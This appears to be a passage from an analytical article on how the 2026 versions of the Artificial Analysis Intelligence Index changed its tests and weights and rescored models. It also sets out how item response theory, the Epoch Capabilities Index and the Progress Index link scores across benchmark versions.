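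Artificial Analysis had been preparing version 5 for months but had held back changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out. In September, because models were improving so quickly, it released part of version 5 early as version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This version added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, two tests of long professional tasks and documents, and removed GPQA Diamond. In the announcement, the company also ranked AI companies by their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI led, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google, one of the three that had tied in January, was seventh.

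Version 4.3 came three days later, according to the changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* page. Claude Fable 5.1 had led GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but the two tied at 53 on version 4.3 because the new tests suited OpenAI's model better. Claude had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but GPT-6 Astra led it by 59.1% to 52.0% on the replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a lead worth 0.7 index points. On AutomationBench-AA, which sets tasks in simulated business software, GPT-6 Astra fully completed 41.6% of tasks without a forbidden action, compared with 32.1% for Claude. GPT-6 Astra also cost less than half as much per task on average across the index, $3.26 against $7.63.

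Artificial Analysis had tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release, which makes the timing of the September changes a little awkward. A tester that changes its index a few days after a launch can see which companies will gain. There is no sign that Artificial Analysis chose its tests on that basis, and the changes ended Anthropic's sole lead. The revisions would still be easier to trust if they followed a fixed schedule.

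Version 5.0 returned to four equal categories, now named Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. By then, none of the ten tests used in January remained in its original form.

### Weights and private tests

The next table gives each test's share of the index in percent. The figures for version 4.0 are the likely weights recovered from published scores, and Artificial Analysis published the others. The patches did not change the weights.

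| Test | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 16.7 | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase | – | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom, then τ³-Banking | 8.3 | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (Hard, 2.1, 4.0) | 16.7 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | 8.3 | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | – | – | – | 15 |
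| CritPt | 6.25 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | 12.5 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6.25 | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience | 12.5 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-LCR | 6.25 | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf | – | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| IFBench | 6.25 | – | – | – | – |
| **Private questions or answers** | **19** | **18** | **40** | **45** | **60** |

Only AA-Omniscience and CritPt were private in January, and together they made up less than a fifth of the score. By October, five of the nine tests had held-out questions or answers. Artificial Analysis most often explained this as a way to prevent gaming.

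Private tests aren't perfectly secret, though. To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to its maker's servers, where a dishonest company could collect them, though not the answers. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together supply 30% of the current score, so readers depend on its judgement for more of the index than they did in January.

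### What rescoring did to the models

The new versions affected models very differently:

| Versions | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
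| 4.3.2 to 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| 4.3.2 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| 4.3.2 to 5.0 | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| 4.3.2 to 5.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |

In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from four points behind Claude Opus 4.8 to ten. The new category weights can't have caused much of this, because applying them to the January tests would have slightly raised the three January leaders' scores. The harder tests must have caused most of it. The three upgraded tests made up half of version 4.1, so Gemini had to lose an average of about 12 percentage points more than Claude on them to fall six points further behind.

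One possible reason is that the new tests favor models that keep working longer. Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA both raised their limits to 250 steps or turns, which doesn't help a model that stops early. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview generated text for only 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 6.4 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a guess, but it fits Gemini's weak results on agent tasks in January.

The September drop is easier to reconstruct. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reproduces a 1 September post by Artificial Analysis that gives the model's score as 66. In that version, Terminal-Bench 2.1 contributed 14.6 points (16% of 91.4), and GPQA Diamond contributed about 5.6 more if Claude scored around 94% on it. Six days later, Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed 5.2 points (10% of 52.0) and GDP.pdf contributed 2.6 (10% of 26.2). About a fifth of the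 index therefore went from contributing 20 points to 8. That accounts for almost the entire drop, so the effects of the other changes must have roughly cancelled out.

Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points both before and after the move to version 5, but this was a coincidence. Most of the tests had changed, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from five points to one. The revised CritPt alone could explain GPT-6 Astra's gain. The model's score on the test rose from at most about 33% to 72%, which was worth nearly four index points. (The 72% is for high effort and the 57 for max, so the match is only approximate.)

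### From 3 points to 12

The largest surprise in version 5 was the fall of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave the standings on 23 October, when the model had just come out and its maker, Moonshot, had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Kimi scored 55 points, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which was three points ahead. Willison noted that no model with open weights, or about to have them, had ever scored so close to the leaders. Four days later, in version 5, Kimi was 12 points behind.

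Four tests account for nearly all of the new gap, and all four were new or revised in version 5:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

That adds up to about 11 points. Kimi almost matched Claude on the other half of the index, which included all four tests kept from version 4.3, and it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

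Artificial Analysis wrote that open-weights models "fall further behind in v5", although only the tests had changed, not the models. The gap probably didn't widen only because open-weights developers had trained for the old public tests and their models did worse on private ones. If that were the whole explanation, the gap should have opened mainly on private tests, but more than half of it comes from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are public. Terminal-Bench-Science is weaker evidence because it was too new for anyone to have practised much. HLE-Diamond is stronger evidence because it consists of cleaned-up questions from an exam that had been public for well over a year.

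A simpler explanation is that Kimi matched the leaders on the skills that version 4.3 covered but was weaker in science research and obscure knowledge. In that case the gap depends on the task, and neither 3 nor 12 is the true figure. A company that wanted a model for command-line work would have seen no gap, but the gap of 12 would have mattered to a biology laboratory.

Models whose weights were already public did much worse. The best of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, scored 36.

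### Why the scores don't form one line

The top scores in successive announcements were 73 in December 2025, 50 in January, 61 in May, 60 in June, 66 on 1 September, 53 a week later and 58 in October. Plotting them on one chart would make AI look worse in October 2026 than in December 2025.

A blogger who writes as datamager ran into this problem in August 2026 when trying to work out how much the best model had improved since January 2025. By the blogger's figures, the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in that time. Artificial Analysis gave the top score in August 2026 as 63, which is still lower than 69.

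Neither adding a constant nor applying a percentage correction makes the newer scores comparable with the older ones. Adding five points to version 4.1 scores recovers the earlier scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview six points short. A percentage correction fails because the size of the drop varies by model. Datamager found that one version change lowered published scores by 30% on average and by 50% for the worst-hit model. No simple correction could work for version 5, because some scores rose and others fell.

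Retesting every old model on the new tests would solve the problem, but it is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, Google has withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the three models tied in January, so it can never get a version 5 score. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page ranked the model fourth out of 215 models in its price class on version 4.3.2. The equivalent ranking on version 5 includes 74 models.

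Globaia, a public dashboard about the pace of AI development, had used the Intelligence Index to chart the best models since 2023. It stopped using the index in November 2026 because version 5 had rescored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer cover the whole period. It now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Item response theory

Schools and examination boards have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory, the statistical method they use, estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The simplest version is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

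P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Elo ratings use a formula of the same shape, but to compare two models rather than a model and a question.

Suppose there are two tests, an old one and a harder new one, and three models. For simplicity, all the questions in a test are equally difficult, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

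| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, withdrawn before the new test existed | 73% | Not taken | 1 |
| B, tested on both | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C, released after the old test was dropped | Not taken | 50% | 3 |

1. Model A's 73% on the old test means that its ability is one unit above the difficulty, so it is 1. Model B's 88% gives it an ability of 2.
2. Model B scored only 27% on the new test. A score of 27% means that ability is one unit below the difficulty, so the new test has a difficulty of 3.
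3. Model C scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 3.

Model C is therefore two units better than model A, even though C's raw score was 50% and A's was 73%. The method also predicts that A would have scored about 12% on the new test and C about 95% on the old one.

Without model B, nobody could tell whether C's 50% came from a strong model on a hard test or a weak model on an easy one. In practice, one link would be far too few, because any oddity in B's results would carry over to every later model, so a good scale needs many models that have taken many of the same tests.

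Item response theory adds little when all the models take the same tests. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared Rasch abilities with plain average scores on a set of online comments and found a correlation of 0.99 and an identical ranking. The method would therefore not have broken the January tie. It does help in comparing the January models with their successors, which took a different set of tests.

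### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and Epoch AI uses the approach for its index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better for ranking two models near 145, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

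The formula also keeps saturated tests from distorting this scale much. It predicts a score close to 100% for a model whose ability is far above a test's difficulty, so another 97% hardly changes the model's estimated ability. In a weighted average like the Intelligence Index, the same 97% adds nearly the full weight of the test to the total. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because very high and very low scores provide little information about its ability.

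The units are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates every score when it adds results, so old scores can shift by a few points. But all the scores stay on one scale, which avoids breaks like those between versions of the Intelligence Index. On Globaia's chart, the best score rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

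Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the formula. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the change gives better-justified margins of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between two models. Each score now has a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its own linked scale, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index also uses item response theory to compare models released years apart, but it draws only on the company's own tests. Its test conditions are therefore more uniform than those in Epoch AI's collection of more than 50 benchmarks, though its range is narrower.

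Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page now charts progress over time with the Progress Index and compares current models with the Intelligence Index. This division is sensible because a buyer in December 2026 wants the hardest and most relevant tests available, and doesn't need the results to be comparable with those from 2024.

Datamager had already built a scale of this kind from old Artificial Analysis leaderboards, with OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1,200. GPT-4 Turbo scored 530, GPT-5 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,900. Open-weights models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5. The blogger hasn't published the code, so these figures are hard to check. The blogger also predicted when the best models would saturate each test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was expected to last until about October, and Artificial Analysis replaced it in September. SciCode and τ³-Banking were expected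 to last beyond 2028, but Artificial Analysis had dropped both by the end of October, so saturation is evidently not the only reason the company retires a test.

Linking has its own weakness because it assumes one underlying ability. If a new test is simply harder, every model's score falls in a predictable way and the method can allow for it. But Kimi K3.1 Pro lost nine points in the move to version 5 while GPT-6 Astra gained four, and no single difficulty setting can produce both results. The method has to treat part of such a change as noise, so the models' places on the scale depend on which tests are included. In Zhu's analysis of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, one dimension explained 79% of the variation, which suggests that assuming one ability is acceptable for tracking progress over several years. The assumption is much less reliable for ranking two models released in the same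 month.

### The standings in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 5.0.1 with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second. The best score on version 5.0 was 58 in late October, so the top score rose seven points within weeks. This time the comparison is almost fair, because only the grading of CritPt changed between the two versions. CritPt counts for a tenth of the index, and even a perfect score on it would have added less than four points to Claude Opus 5.5's total.

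Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first, costs $26.54 per task at this setting, compared with $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 also takes 44 minutes for an average task. The effort setting affects scores even more than it did in January. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max effort but 35 at low effort, one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at max.

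Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag behind the leaders in days rather than points, by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
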